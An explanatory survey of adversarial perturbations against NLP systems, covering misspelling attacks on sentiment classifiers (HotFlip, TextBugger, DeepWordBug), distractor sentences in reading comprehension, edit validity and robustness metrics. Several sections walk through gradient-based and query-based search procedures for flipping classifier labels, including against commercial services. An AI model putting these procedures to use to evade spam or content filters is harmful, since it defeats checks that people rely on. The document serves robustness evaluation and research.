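# Misspellings and Irrelevant Sentences That Change the Answers of Language Models

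## The tasks, the systems and the two kinds of edit

Computer systems that process language sometimes change their output after a very small change to the input, even when a human reader would see no reason for it. Researchers call an input change made to test for this a perturbation. Misspellings and added sentences are both perturbations, but they cause rather different failures.

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of a film review that reads "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness". A program that classifies reviews by tone correctly labels it positive. Changing "beautiful" to "beuatiful" turns the label negative, and so does dropping the "o" from "downbeat". Both changes are character edits, which insert, delete, swap or replace letters inside words. The term covers both accidental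 typos and deliberate attacks.

The other example comes from Jia and Liang (2017), *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. It uses a paragraph about Super Bowl 50, which mentions that quarterback John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a system named BiDAF answered John Elway. Jia and Liang then made a new sentence by altering details of the question and supplying a false answer, and added it to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." BiDAF then answered Jeff Dean. The correct answer is still John Elway, because the new sentence is about a different game and gives a jersey number rather than an age. A distractor is a sentence or passage added to an input that leaves the correct answer unchanged.

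### Sentiment classification

The task in the film-review example is sentiment classification. The system takes a text, computes a probability for each of a fixed set of labels, usually positive and negative, and returns the most probable one. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives an example in which the attack replaces whole words, though the arithmetic is the same for letters. The classifier rated a review positive with 78% confidence. After the attack changed "quite honestly" to "utterly frankly" and "probably" to "presumably", the classifier rated it negative with 59.9% confidence. Since the two probabilities sum to 100%, the probability of the positive label had fallen from 78% to 40.1%, and the label flipped when that probability dropped below 50%. A review that starts at 55% needs a much smaller change to flip, so a flipped label alone shows little about how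 far an edit moved the model's probabilities.

Two collections of film reviews recur in the experiments. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank consists of sentences from reviews, which people rated for tone on a five-step scale. Researchers reduce the scale to two labels by merging the two negative steps, merging the two positive steps and dropping the neutral sentences. This leaves 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing, according to *Assessing State-of-the-Art Sentiment Models on State-of-the-Art Sentiment Datasets* (2017). A larger version, SST-2, has about 67,000 training examples and belongs to *GLUE*, a suite of nine English tests that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled. Pruthi and colleagues point out that SST-2 includes phrases as well as whole sentences and that scores on it are slightly higher, so figures from the two versions are not directly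 comparable.

The other collection is Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, which most papers call IMDB. It has 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, all of them "highly polar", so few are lukewarm. The usual score on both collections is accuracy, the share of test texts that the system labels correctly. Accuracy on unperturbed texts is called clean accuracy. When the two labels are equally common, guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%.

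### Extractive reading comprehension

BiDAF's task was extractive reading comprehension. Given a passage and a question, the system must answer by marking a stretch of the passage, called a span, rather than writing its own text.

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built the standard dataset for this task, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*). They drew paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and paid crowdworkers to ask up to five questions about each paragraph and highlight the answers in it. This produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. They told the workers to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting, since a question that repeats the passage's wording reveals where the answer is. These precautions seem to have worked only in part. Jia and Liang cite Weissenborn and colleagues, who argue that a system can answer many of the questions by matching keywords and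 picking out something of the right type, such as a person's name.

Two scores are in use. Exact match is the percentage of questions on which the system's span is identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for overlap. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". For F1, the scorer treats the system's answer and the reference answer as unordered bags of words and computes two fractions. Precision (P) is the share of the words in the system's answer that also occur in the reference, and recall (R) is the share of the reference's words that the system's answer contains. Then

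F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system marks "monsoon trough". Rajpurkar and colleagues mention this pair of answers as a typical human disagreement. Without "the", the reference has four words. Both of the system's words are in it, so P = 2/2 = 1. The system found two of the four, so R = 2/4 = 0.5. F1 is (2 × 1 × 0.5) / 1.5, about 0.67, while exact match is 0. Each test question has at least three human answers. The scorer keeps the best F1 over the available references for each question, then averages these scores over all questions.

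The answer "Jeff Dean" has an F1 of 0 when the correct answer is "John Elway". But a wrong answer scores above 0 if it shares words with the correct one. "Champ Bowl XXXIV" shares one word in three with "Super Bowl XXXIII" and scores 0.33, so an average F1 of 40% does not mean that the system got 40% of the questions right. The practical ceiling is also below 100%. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one human answer against the others, people reached 86.8% F1 and 77.0% exact match, and most of the mismatches came from inessential words at the edges of the span. On the revised version of the data, which later papers use, people score 91.2% and 82.3%.

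### Three generations of systems

All the systems in these experiments, apart from a few simple baselines, are neural networks. Each network first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called a vector. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's internal numbers, called parameters or weights. A gradient gives, for each parameter, the direction and rate at which the network's error would change if that parameter increased slightly.

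The oldest of the three generations combines word vectors with a recurrent network, which reads the text one word at a time and carries a running state from each word to the next. One example is the film-review classifier in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016). Its dictionary held 10,000 frequent words, each with a vector of 128 numbers, and a single symbol stood for every other word. It therefore treated a misspelling outside the dictionary like any other unknown word. The network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent design with a memory cell that lets it keep or discard earlier information. BiDAF, introduced in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016), belongs to the same generation, although it also builds a vector from each word's characters. It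 runs LSTMs over the passage and question in both directions and computes a similarity between every passage word and every question word. From these similarities it derives, for each position in the passage, one probability that the answer starts there and another that it ends there, and it returns the span with the highest product of the two. The model has about 2.6 million parameters. An ensemble of twelve copies reached 81.1% F1 on SQuAD, and a BiDAF ensemble gave the answer "Jeff Dean".

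Pretrained encoders came next, and the best known is BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). It is a transformer, in which every token's vector draws directly on those of all the other tokens instead of receiving information passed along word by word. In pretraining, the network learns to predict 15% of the tokens in 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, most of them blanked out, from the context on both sides. In fine-tuning, it continues training on labelled examples of one task, which takes a few hours at most on a single graphics processor. For sentiment, a small output layer predicts the label from the vector of a special symbol at the start of the text; for SQuAD, the network scores each token as a possible start and end of the answer. BERT's vocabulary holds 30,000 word pieces, so a misspelled word usually breaks into several fragments instead of becoming one unknown symbol.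 The larger version, with 340 million parameters, scored 94.9% on SST-2, and an ensemble trained with some additional questions reached 93.2% F1 on SQuAD, above the human score of 91.2%.

Large language models can perform tasks without being fine-tuned for each one. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters, to predict what comes next in a text, then gave it tasks as text without changing its weights. In the zero-shot setting, the input, or prompt, contains only an instruction. A one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and a few-shot prompt typically adds 10 to 100. Solved examples may also include intermediate steps, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls chain-of-thought prompting. Brown and colleagues had reason to hope that these models would be harder to mislead. A large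 model fine-tuned on a narrow set of examples can learn accidental regularities in that set, so its benchmark score, even at the human level, may overstate how well it can do the task. A model given only an instruction has no such set to overfit, though it may still have learned regularities in its pretraining text. In one of their tests, GPT-3 had to restore words by removing random symbols, and larger versions made better use of the examples in the prompt. Prompts also provide more places to perturb the input, since the instruction and solved examples are text too.

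### What an attacker can see

An attack is white-box if the attacker can read the model's internal values, especially its gradients. *HotFlip* (2017), the standard white-box method for changing letters, uses gradients to pick the letter whose replacement should most increase the classifier's error. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces an example in which replacing one letter changes the topic the classifier assigns to a sentence.

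A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) describes the usual procedure, which is to alter the text, query the classifier, and repeat until the output is wrong. Jia and Liang note that searching for a successful edit is easier when the model returns its probabilities and not only its answer, because the probabilities show whether a failed edit still moved the model toward a wrong answer.

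### From images to text

The idea of searching for such inputs came from computer vision. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image's pixel values that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label. For every image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. In one series of photographs that the network had classified correctly, it labelled every altered version "ostrich". They named these inputs adversarial examples. Random noise did far less damage. Networks still classified handwritten digits correctly about half the time when there was so much noise that people could hardly read them, but never classified the deliberately altered digits correctly, even though the changes were much smaller. Many of the altered images also misled other networks, including some trained on different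 data.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only a weighted sum. If an image has n pixel values whose weights have average size m, and an attacker moves every value by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by ε × m × n. With ε = 0.007, m = 0.01 and n = 100,000, it grows by 7, although no pixel has visibly changed. The gradient with respect to the input gives the direction for each pixel, so the attack needs only one gradient computation.

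Text can't be changed by such small amounts, because a pixel can become 0.7% brighter but there is no letter between "a" and "b". Papernot and colleagues faced this problem when they applied the method to their film-review classifier. The gradient gives a direction in the space of word vectors, but there may be no word at the point it leads to. They chose the dictionary word that best matched the direction and repeated the step until the classification flipped. On their 2,000 training reviews, replacing about 9 words out of 71 on average was enough to make the classifier wrong every time. The published procedure has no step that preserves the review's meaning, so the result shows that gradients can be used to steer a text classifier, but not whether the altered reviews still deserved their old labels.

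That doubt rarely arises with images, because an edit too small to see cannot change what the image shows. Every edit to a text is visible, as Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge, and a small one can reverse the meaning, in which case a classifier is right to change its answer. *HotFlip* gives the example of replacing "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie". Changing a single letter can have the same effect, as when "not funny" becomes "now funny".

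The misspelling "Beuatiful" is the closer of the two edits to the altered photograph, because it changes the output without changing the meaning. This fault is known as oversensitivity. The Jeff Dean sentence exploits the opposite fault, which Jia and Liang call overstability: the system treats two texts as equivalent although their meanings differ. Their example is a pair of sentences, one about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 and the other about Tadakatsu moving there in 1881. A human reader sees two different events, but a system that relies on shared words may accept either sentence as the answer to a question about Tesla.

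## When an edit is a fair test

A changed answer counts against a system only if the old answer is still right. Jia and Liang built this condition into their definition of an adversary, a function A that takes a test example (a paragraph p, a question q and a correct answer a) and returns an altered example (p′, q′, a′). The function may also use f, the system under test. The altered example has to be valid, meaning that a human would judge a′ to be the correct answer to q′ given p′. It also has to be close to the original, but Jia and Liang don't specify what counts as close.

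Their definition allows an edit to change the correct answer, as long as the answer key changes to match. Misspellings and distractors are meant to keep the correct answer the same, so these edits are valid if a careful human reader would still give the original correct answer.

Jia and Liang then compare two averages over a test set D of |D| examples:

Acc(f) = (1/|D|) × Σ v((p, q, a), f)

Adv(f) = (1/|D|) × Σ v(A(p, q, a, f), f)

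Here v is the F1 score of the system's answer. Acc is the standard accuracy and Adv is the adversarial accuracy, which differs only in that A alters each example before f answers it. The formula for Adv doesn't account for whether the edits are valid. If 10 edits in 100 change the correct answer but the answer key stays the same, a perfect reader scores only about 90%, and the missing 10 points appear to be the reader's errors.

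Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, list four constraints that an attack may have to meet to stay close to the original text: keep the meaning, keep the grammar, change few characters, and not make a reader suspect tampering. In their examples from a line of Shakespeare, "Shall I compares thee" breaks only the grammar constraint, while "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but looks suspicious. Which constraints apply depends on the attacker. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs correct grammar, whereas people who share a pirated document know that someone has altered it and don't mind. Attacks that misspell words don't try to meet the grammar constraint.

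An edit that preserves the meaning of a text usually leaves the correct answer unchanged, but Morris and colleagues mention an exception. If the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label.

### Oversensitivity and overstability

Misspellings test for oversensitivity, because a system's output should stay the same when the meaning of its input does. Distractors test for overstability, where a system treats two texts as equivalent even though they differ in a way that matters to the task.

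It is less obvious when a distractor is a fair test. Jia and Liang's passage describes how Tesla left for Prague in January 1880, and the question asks which city he moved to that year. Adding "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" would be an invalid edit, because it contradicts the passage and leaves the question without a single right answer. The edit is valid if the added sentence is instead "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", which concerns another man and another year, so the answer is still Prague. A system that switches to Chicago shows overstability, because it treats the sentence about Tadakatsu as if it were the one about Tesla.

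The two faults need different repairs, even though in both the output changes while the correct answer stays the same. A program that merged similar strings before the system read them would help with misspellings. But if it also merged "XXXIV" with "XXXIII", the Jeff Dean sentence would match the question about Super Bowl XXXIII more closely.

Jia and Liang added sentences partly because this makes it easier to keep the test valid. Most edits to an existing sentence change its meaning, and automatic paraphrasing was unreliable. They put the new sentence at the end of the paragraph because a sentence in the middle could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. They checked 100 added sentences that had misled BiDAF and found one that a reader could take as an answer to the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which was too close in meaning.

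### Misspellings that a reader cannot undo

Morris and colleagues write that misspelling attacks preserve meaning as long as human readers can correct the misspellings. To correct one, a reader has to notice the error and work out what the writer meant. Both are easy with "beuatiful", which is not a word and closely resembles only "beautiful".

The slip from "not funny" to "now funny" fails at the first step. "The jokes are now funny" is good English, so a reader would not notice the slip, and the edit is invalid. The same edit is valid in "The jokes are now funny, and I walked out after twenty minutes", because many readers would suspect a slip and restore "not". It is also valid if the task is to decide whether the text is about films or football, since the answer is the same with either word. Validity therefore depends on the text and the task, and cannot be established once for a whole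 type of edit.

Typos in numbers are worse than typos in words, because a wrong number rarely looks wrong. The answer to "A school shares 48 pencils equally among 4 classes. How many does each class get?" is 12. If an edit changes 48 to 84, the answer becomes 21. A model that answers 21 has solved the problem it received, but a scorer using the old key marks it wrong. *Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) suggests that a model given a corrupted problem may turn it into a coherent one and solve that, so its answer is wrong only relative to what the user meant. Programs that corrupt characters at random therefore need a rule to leave digits unchanged. In the experiments in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), corrupted numerals account for most of the failures on arithmetic problems.

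A misspelling that forms another word may or may not be a fair test. Deleting one letter turns "a warm film" into "a war film". The new phrase no longer tells the reader whether the reviewer liked the film, so the edit has removed the evidence for the label without reversing it. In an example from Morris and colleagues, adding one letter to the review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" makes it begin "Skip the films" and reverses BERT's prediction. This edit is a fair test because, although "films" is also a real word, the advice to skip the film is as clear as before.

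### How often automatic attacks produce invalid edits

An automatic attack keeps any edit that changes the model's output. An edit that reverses the meaning of the text changes the output of a good classifier, so an attack with weak safeguards tends to collect invalid edits.

Morris and colleagues measured how well two prominent attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, preserved the meaning of the text they altered. Both attacks replace words with supposed synonyms until the classifier errs, so the results do not carry over directly to misspellings. Judges compared the original and altered texts and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the meaning was preserved. Morris and colleagues set the pass mark at 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one case, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy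 motorbike". The classifier changed its label from positive to negative, which seems reasonable given the new wording.

They then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its rules. Replacement words needed vectors closer to those of the original words, the edited sentence had to be closer to the original by a similar measure, and a grammar checker had to find no new errors. The average ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on the three datasets that people judged. The share of texts for which the attack found a successful edit against BERT classifiers fell from 85–95% to 5–15% across five datasets.

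The experiment shows that most of TextFooler's success depended on lenient rules. It doesn't show that only 5–15% of the texts were open to a fair attack, because strict thresholds also reject some valid edits, and a different kind of edit might have succeeded where synonyms failed. The same leniency had distorted the comparison between TextFooler and GeneticAttack. TextFooler had reported the higher success rate, but under equal rules GeneticAttack's search did slightly better, with 95.0% against 91.1% under the lenient rules and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones.

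Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, used human judgement to help build a test set, AdvGLUE. They took five tasks from the GLUE suite and ran automatic attacks against BERT, its retrained variant RoBERTa, and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They kept an altered text only if it misled all three. If an attack altered words, at least 85% of the words in the text also had to stay unchanged. Five crowdworkers then labelled each remaining text, and it entered the benchmark if at least four agreed on a label and that label matched the original. To qualify, workers had to get at least 85% of practice examples right.

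According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of the generated examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators as well, but the detailed counts support a weaker claim. On the sentiment task, automatic filters removed an average of about 78 in every 100 examples from the five attacks on words, and annotators removed another 12. An example that the filters removed may have been valid but failed to fool one of the other models. The annotators rejected about 53% of the examples they saw on the sentiment task and up to 71% on the other tasks.

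The annotators rejected misspellings less often than synonyms. On the sentiment task, they rejected about 22% of the examples they saw from TextBugger, an attack that misspells the most influential words, and about 63% of those from TextFooler. On the other four tasks, TextBugger's rejection rate ranged from about 26% to 54%. These rates don't apply to misspellings in general, because the annotators saw only edits that had misled three models, and edits that change the meaning are likely to mislead models. Invalid edits seem to be rare when nobody selects them for their effect. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that 99.8% of the perturbed questions they had checked kept all the crucial information.

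Models from 2021 still scored poorly with the invalid examples removed. The best of them, DeBERTa, averaged 60.9 on AdvGLUE, compared with 92.7 on GLUE. But Wang and colleagues had kept only texts that three similar models got wrong, so a low score shows that faults carry over from one model to another and is a poor measure of how often a model would fail on ordinary edited text.

### What it means that people are unaffected

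Papers on misspellings often argue that their tests are valid because people easily read jumbled words. A text that circulated on the internet in the early 2000s claimed that research at Cambridge had found the order of letters unimportant, but there was no such research. In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) tracked the eye movements of 30 students as they read 80 sentences in which letters had changed places in about 40% of the words.

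| Position of the swapped letters | Example | Words per minute | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | – |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% |
| At the end | problme | 189 | 26% |
| At the beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

The students answered comprehension questions with high accuracy, but half said there were a few words they had not understood. Replacing letters slows reading far more than swapping them. In an earlier experiment that Rayner and colleagues cite, reading time doubled when similar-looking letters replaced those inside a word, as in "pncblem", and quadrupled when different-looking letters replaced those at the beginning, as in "fyoblem". Comprehension also suffered in most of those conditions.

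"Unaffected" can therefore mean that readers give the same answer, that they read as fast, that they understand every word or that they notice nothing. Some of these can be true without the others. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge notes on its page about the hoax that people often don't notice such misspellings, even though the misspellings slow them down. Validity requires only that readers give the same answer, so a valid edit can still slow them down. However, people's ability to read "probelm" easily isn't evidence that they can read text with letters replaced at random, so a study that replaces letters needs to test people on its own material.

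### Average-case noise and worst-case attacks

The rules of a test allow a set of valid edits to each text. A test with average-case noise samples edits from this set at random, or copies the errors people make, and a text's score is the average over those edits. A worst-case attack searches for an edit that makes the system fail, and the text's score is the lowest that any edit in the set produces. The worst-case score is never higher than the average-case score and can be much lower.

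Suppose a random misspelling flips a correct answer 3% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance that 50 misspellings all fail is 0.97^50, or about 22%, so an attacker who may try 50 succeeds about 78% of the time. The success rate is 26% with 10 attempts and 95% with 100. Two papers could therefore correctly report that the same system loses 3% or 78% of its correct answers to typing errors, depending on whether they test one random misspelling or let an attacker try 50.

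Attempts on the same text are not fully independent, because they share that text. If 6% of reviews lie so close to the boundary between the labels that half of all misspellings flip them, and the other 94% never flip, the average flip rate is still 3%. But fifty attempts will flip nearly all of the 6% and none of the rest, so the attacker succeeds on about 6% of reviews, not 78%. Differences between texts in how easily they flip always lower the success rate. Other kinds of dependence raise it. If every review has exactly 100 possible misspellings, 3 of which flip it, an attacker who tries 50 different ones succeeds about 88% of the time. A real attacker needs fewer attempts, because they use gradients or the model's probabilities to choose misspellings instead of drawing them at random. An average-case result therefore puts only loose limits on the worst case, and researchers have to measure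 each separately.

Which of them matters depends on who makes the edits. A customer who types carelessly makes errors by accident, but a spammer looks for edits that make the model fail. Jia and Liang mention spam detection as a task where resisting attack is a goal in itself.

People also do worse under worst-case scoring. Jia and Liang's human readers scored 89.2% F1 with one randomly chosen distractor per paragraph, but 79.5% when only the worst result over up to five distractors counted. Much of that difference comes from the scoring, since if five groups read the same unaltered paragraph, one would quite probably make a mistake.

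### Attack success, flips and lost points

Papers report failures using several measures that are easy to confuse. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct inputs for which the attack finds an edit that makes the system answer incorrectly. Flip rate is the share of all inputs on which the output changes, whether or not either output is correct. The drop in points is accuracy before the edits minus accuracy after them.

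Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. With misspellings added to the questions, 70 of those 800 answers become wrong, 30 wrong answers become right, and 20 wrong answers change to other wrong answers.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in points | 80% − 76% | 4 points |
| Relative drop | 4 / 80 | 5% |
| Success rate | 70 / 800 | 8.75% |
| Flip rate | (70 + 30 + 20) / 1,000 | 12% |

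The drop in accuracy is the smallest number because gains offset some of the losses. An actual attack usually skips questions the model already gets wrong, so there are no gains, and accuracy after the attack is clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate. With the numbers above, that is 80% × 0.9125, or 73%.

None of these measures corrects for invalid edits. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate a curated success rate, which counts only the successes that pass all their filters. For TextBugger on the sentiment task, the success rate was 88.1% and the curated rate was 8.9%. The curated rate is too strict as an estimate of valid successes because the filters also remove valid edits that fail to fool a second model.

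All three measures also miss an edit's effect when the answer stays the same. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model whose probability for "yes" falls from 95% to 85% after an edit. The answer is still "yes", so the flip rate does not count this change. They recommend comparing the probabilities directly when the model's probabilities are available.

### Models that do not repeat themselves

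The classifiers of 2017 always gave the same output for the same input. Large language models usually choose each token partly at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the choice is, so the same question can get different answers even without an edit.

Random variation between runs affects the measures unequally. If a model gets a certain question right in 80% of runs and answers the unchanged question twice, the chance that one answer is right and the other wrong is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. A study that ran the original once and a misspelled version once would therefore record a flip rate of about 32% on such questions even if the misspelling had no effect. Random variation doesn't inflate the drop in points on average, because random gains and losses cancel. It inflates attack success the most. If a model errs in 3% of runs, an attacker who tries 50 edits that have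 no effect will still see at least one wrong answer about 78% of the time. This calculation assumes that runs are independent, which is a good assumption here because the model samples each answer afresh.

The remedy is to run the unedited input many times and check whether the edit changes the results more than repetition does. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) suggests at least ten runs. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question once, so they treat their estimate of the variation due to edits as an upper limit.

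Yang and colleagues show that a repeated-run baseline may not be enough, depending on the claim. They made four kinds of edit to 100 medical cases, such as swapping the patient's gender or adding expressions of doubt, and asked two Llama models three yes-or-no questions about each case. With ten answers per prompt, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed more change than repetition alone would explain. In 12 of those 14, however, the effect could not be distinguished from that of a paraphrase meant to alter a similar share of the tokens. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may account for part of the difference in results. The second comparison would also be too strict if the paraphrase shifted the meaning slightly.

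Repeated runs can support the claim that a model reacts to misspellings. To claim that it reacts to misspellings in particular, and not to any change of wording, researchers also need a comparison with correctly spelled paraphrases.

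## Changing letters to flip a sentiment classifier

A twenty-word film review allows well over a thousand one-letter edits, and many of them don't change the classifier's label, so an attacker has to search for one that does. The methods published up to 2022 differ mainly in how they search. Some use the model's gradients, some use only its output probabilities, and one tries every edit.

### Using gradients to choose a letter

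*HotFlip*, by Ebrahimi and colleagues, attacks classifiers that read text one character at a time. They receive each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one slot for every symbol in the alphabet, which holds 1 in that character's slot and 0 in all the others. Replacing letter a with letter b therefore changes only two numbers in the input, setting slot a to 0 and slot b to 1.

Let J be the classifier's loss, a measure of error that rises as the probability of the correct label falls. The attack takes the gradient of J with respect to the input slots, not the weights. Write g(a) and g(b) for its entries at the two slots, so that g(b) is the rate at which J changes as the number in slot b increases. If these rates stayed constant over the whole step, lowering slot a by 1 would change J by −g(a), and raising slot b by 1 would change it by g(b). Together,

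change in J ≈ g(b) − g(a).

The attack computes this difference for every position and every replacement letter, then makes the replacement with the largest value.

Suppose a classifier gives the review "a great film" an 80% probability of being positive, which is correct. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 0.22. The label flips at 50%, which corresponds to a loss of 0.69. Some invented gradient entries give these estimates:

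| Replacement | g(a), old letter | g(b), new letter | Estimated change in J |
|---|---|---|---|
| great → grxat | −0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| great → gteat | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| film → filk | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The attack picks "grxat" and predicts a loss of 1.62, or a 20% probability of "positive". Running the classifier on the altered review might give a loss of 1.10, or 33%. The prediction is inaccurate because the rates don't stay constant over a step as large as 0 to 1. But it only has to be accurate enough to find an edit that works, as it does here.

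A 200-character text with an alphabet of 70 symbols has 13,800 possible single-character replacements, and testing each one would take a separate run of the classifier. With the gradient, one forward and one backward pass is enough to estimate the effect of all of them.

When one replacement is not enough, Ebrahimi and colleagues use a beam search. It keeps the ten most promising altered texts, computes a new gradient for each, makes one more replacement in each, and again keeps the best ten. It recomputes the gradient because the first edit can change the effect of the second. The search handles insertions and deletions the same way, since inserting a letter amounts to replacing every later letter in the word with the one before it. To compare edits that involve different numbers of replacements, the attack divides the estimate for N replacements by √(2N).

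The letter experiments tested a classifier of news topics, not sentiment. The classifier, a convolutional network feeding an LSTM, sorted short items from AG's News into four topics after training on 120,000 of them. The attacker could alter at most 10% of the characters and could not produce a word already in the vocabulary. The classifier was right on 91.7% of the 7,600 test items, and an attack that only replaced letters succeeded 98.2% of the time, which leaves an accuracy below 2%. In a run on a tenth of the test set, the attack altered an average of 4.18% of the characters, or about eight in an item of 200. The examples printed in the paper change a single letter, so they are easier than the average case. In one, the classifier had given the correct topic a probability of only 57% before the edit. Crowdworkers who sorted the items had a median accuracy of 87.5% on clean items and 85.7%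 on altered ones.

*HotFlip* tests sentiment only by replacing whole words, on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Under strict rules about similarity of meaning, these replacements flipped the classifier's label on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had labelled correctly. The paper provides a method for choosing which letters to change, but the evidence that changing letters flips a classifier's sentiment label comes from other work.

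The method also needs a model that reads individual characters, whereas BERT reads word pieces. In *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) get around this by using gradients to find the most vulnerable words and then replacing a word piece with a similar-looking one. This has nearly the same effect as changing a letter or two.

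### Ranking words from the outputs alone

An attacker without gradients can still find out which words a prediction depends on by removing words and checking how the prediction changes. Two black-box attacks use this idea. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) introduced DeepWordBug in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) describe the other attack, TextBugger, in *TextBugger*, and its misspellings also went into the AdvGLUE test set.

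In an invented example, a classifier gives the review "The plot is thin but the acting is wonderful" a 91% probability of being positive. The attacker deletes one word at a time and records the new probability.

| Word removed | Probability of "positive" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 55% | 36 points |
| but | 80% | 11 points |
| acting | 87% | 4 points |
| thin | 97% | −6 points |

Deleting "wonderful" causes the largest drop in the probability of a positive label, so the attacker tries misspelling that word first. "Wodnerful" lowers the probability to 63%, "wonderul" to 60% and "w0nderful", with a zero, to 56%. The attacker keeps the zero, but the label is still positive, so the attacker moves on to the next word, "but". Splitting it into "b ut" lowers the probability to 47%, and the label becomes negative. The attack took nine deletions and a handful of misspellings, while trying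 every one-letter edit of "wonderful" alone would have taken more than two hundred queries.

TextBugger follows this procedure closely. On a long review, it first scores each sentence separately and starts with the one that most strongly favours the current label. For each word, it compares up to five candidate edits and keeps the one that most lowers the probability of that label. It stops when the label flips, or fails if a similarity score between the old and new texts drops to 0.8 or below. Four of the candidates are character edits: inserting a space inside a short word, deleting an inner letter, swapping two inner letters, and replacing a letter with a look-alike or a neighbour on the keyboard. The fifth replaces the whole word with one of similar meaning. TextBugger's results therefore do not measure misspelling alone, although the attack chose this edit less often than most of the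 others.

DeepWordBug, a cruder attack, ranks words by replacing each one with the symbol for an unknown word instead of deleting it. Some variants compare the prediction for the text up to and including a word with the prediction for the text before that word. DeepWordBug then misspells the top-ranked words with random letters, at any position, until it reaches its edit limit, without checking whether the label has already flipped.

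The choice of misspelling hardly matters against a model that looks up whole words in a dictionary, because nearly every misspelling becomes the same unknown symbol. Gao and colleagues point out that this symbol may itself favor one label. In a collection of spam and legitimate emails, 70% of the unknown words occurred in spam, so misspelling a word there hides the original word from the classifier and also pushes the prediction toward "spam".

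The table gives the results on reviews with two labels. DeepWordBug could make up to 30 edits, and each figure is for its most effective ranking method. The TextBugger rows are for its white-box version, which ranks words by gradient. Li and colleagues report TextBugger's success rates, which are converted here to accuracies assuming they count only reviews the model first got right. Random edits are also limited to 30 in the DeepWordBug rows, and they change 10% of the words in the TextBugger rows.

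| Attack | Model | Reviews | No edits | Random edits | Chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | LSTM reading words | Amazon | 95.5% | 93.9% | 36.2% |
| DeepWordBug | LSTM reading words | Yelp | 95.9% | 95.4% | 34.5% |
| DeepWordBug | Convolutional network reading characters | Amazon | 95.2% | 93.4% | 46.4% |
| TextBugger | Logistic regression | IMDB | 82.1% | 79.9% | 3.9% |
| TextBugger | Convolutional network | IMDB | 89.4% | 88.2% | 8.5% |
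| TextBugger | LSTM | IMDB | 90.7% | 90.0% | 12.1% |

The two rightmost columns differ from each other far more than the two before them do. Misspelling thirty random words lowers the LSTM's accuracy by less than two points, compared with about sixty when the words are chosen. Most of the attack's effect therefore comes from finding the few words that determine the classification.

TextBugger changed fewer words, between 4% and 7%, or about 9 to 15 in an average-length IMDB review. Its black-box version also worked on commercial services. Against Amazon's sentiment service, which labelled 75.3% of the IMDB reviews correctly before the attack, its success rate was 100%, and it changed 1.2% of the words. Against Google's, which labelled 85.3% correctly, its success rate was 70.1%.

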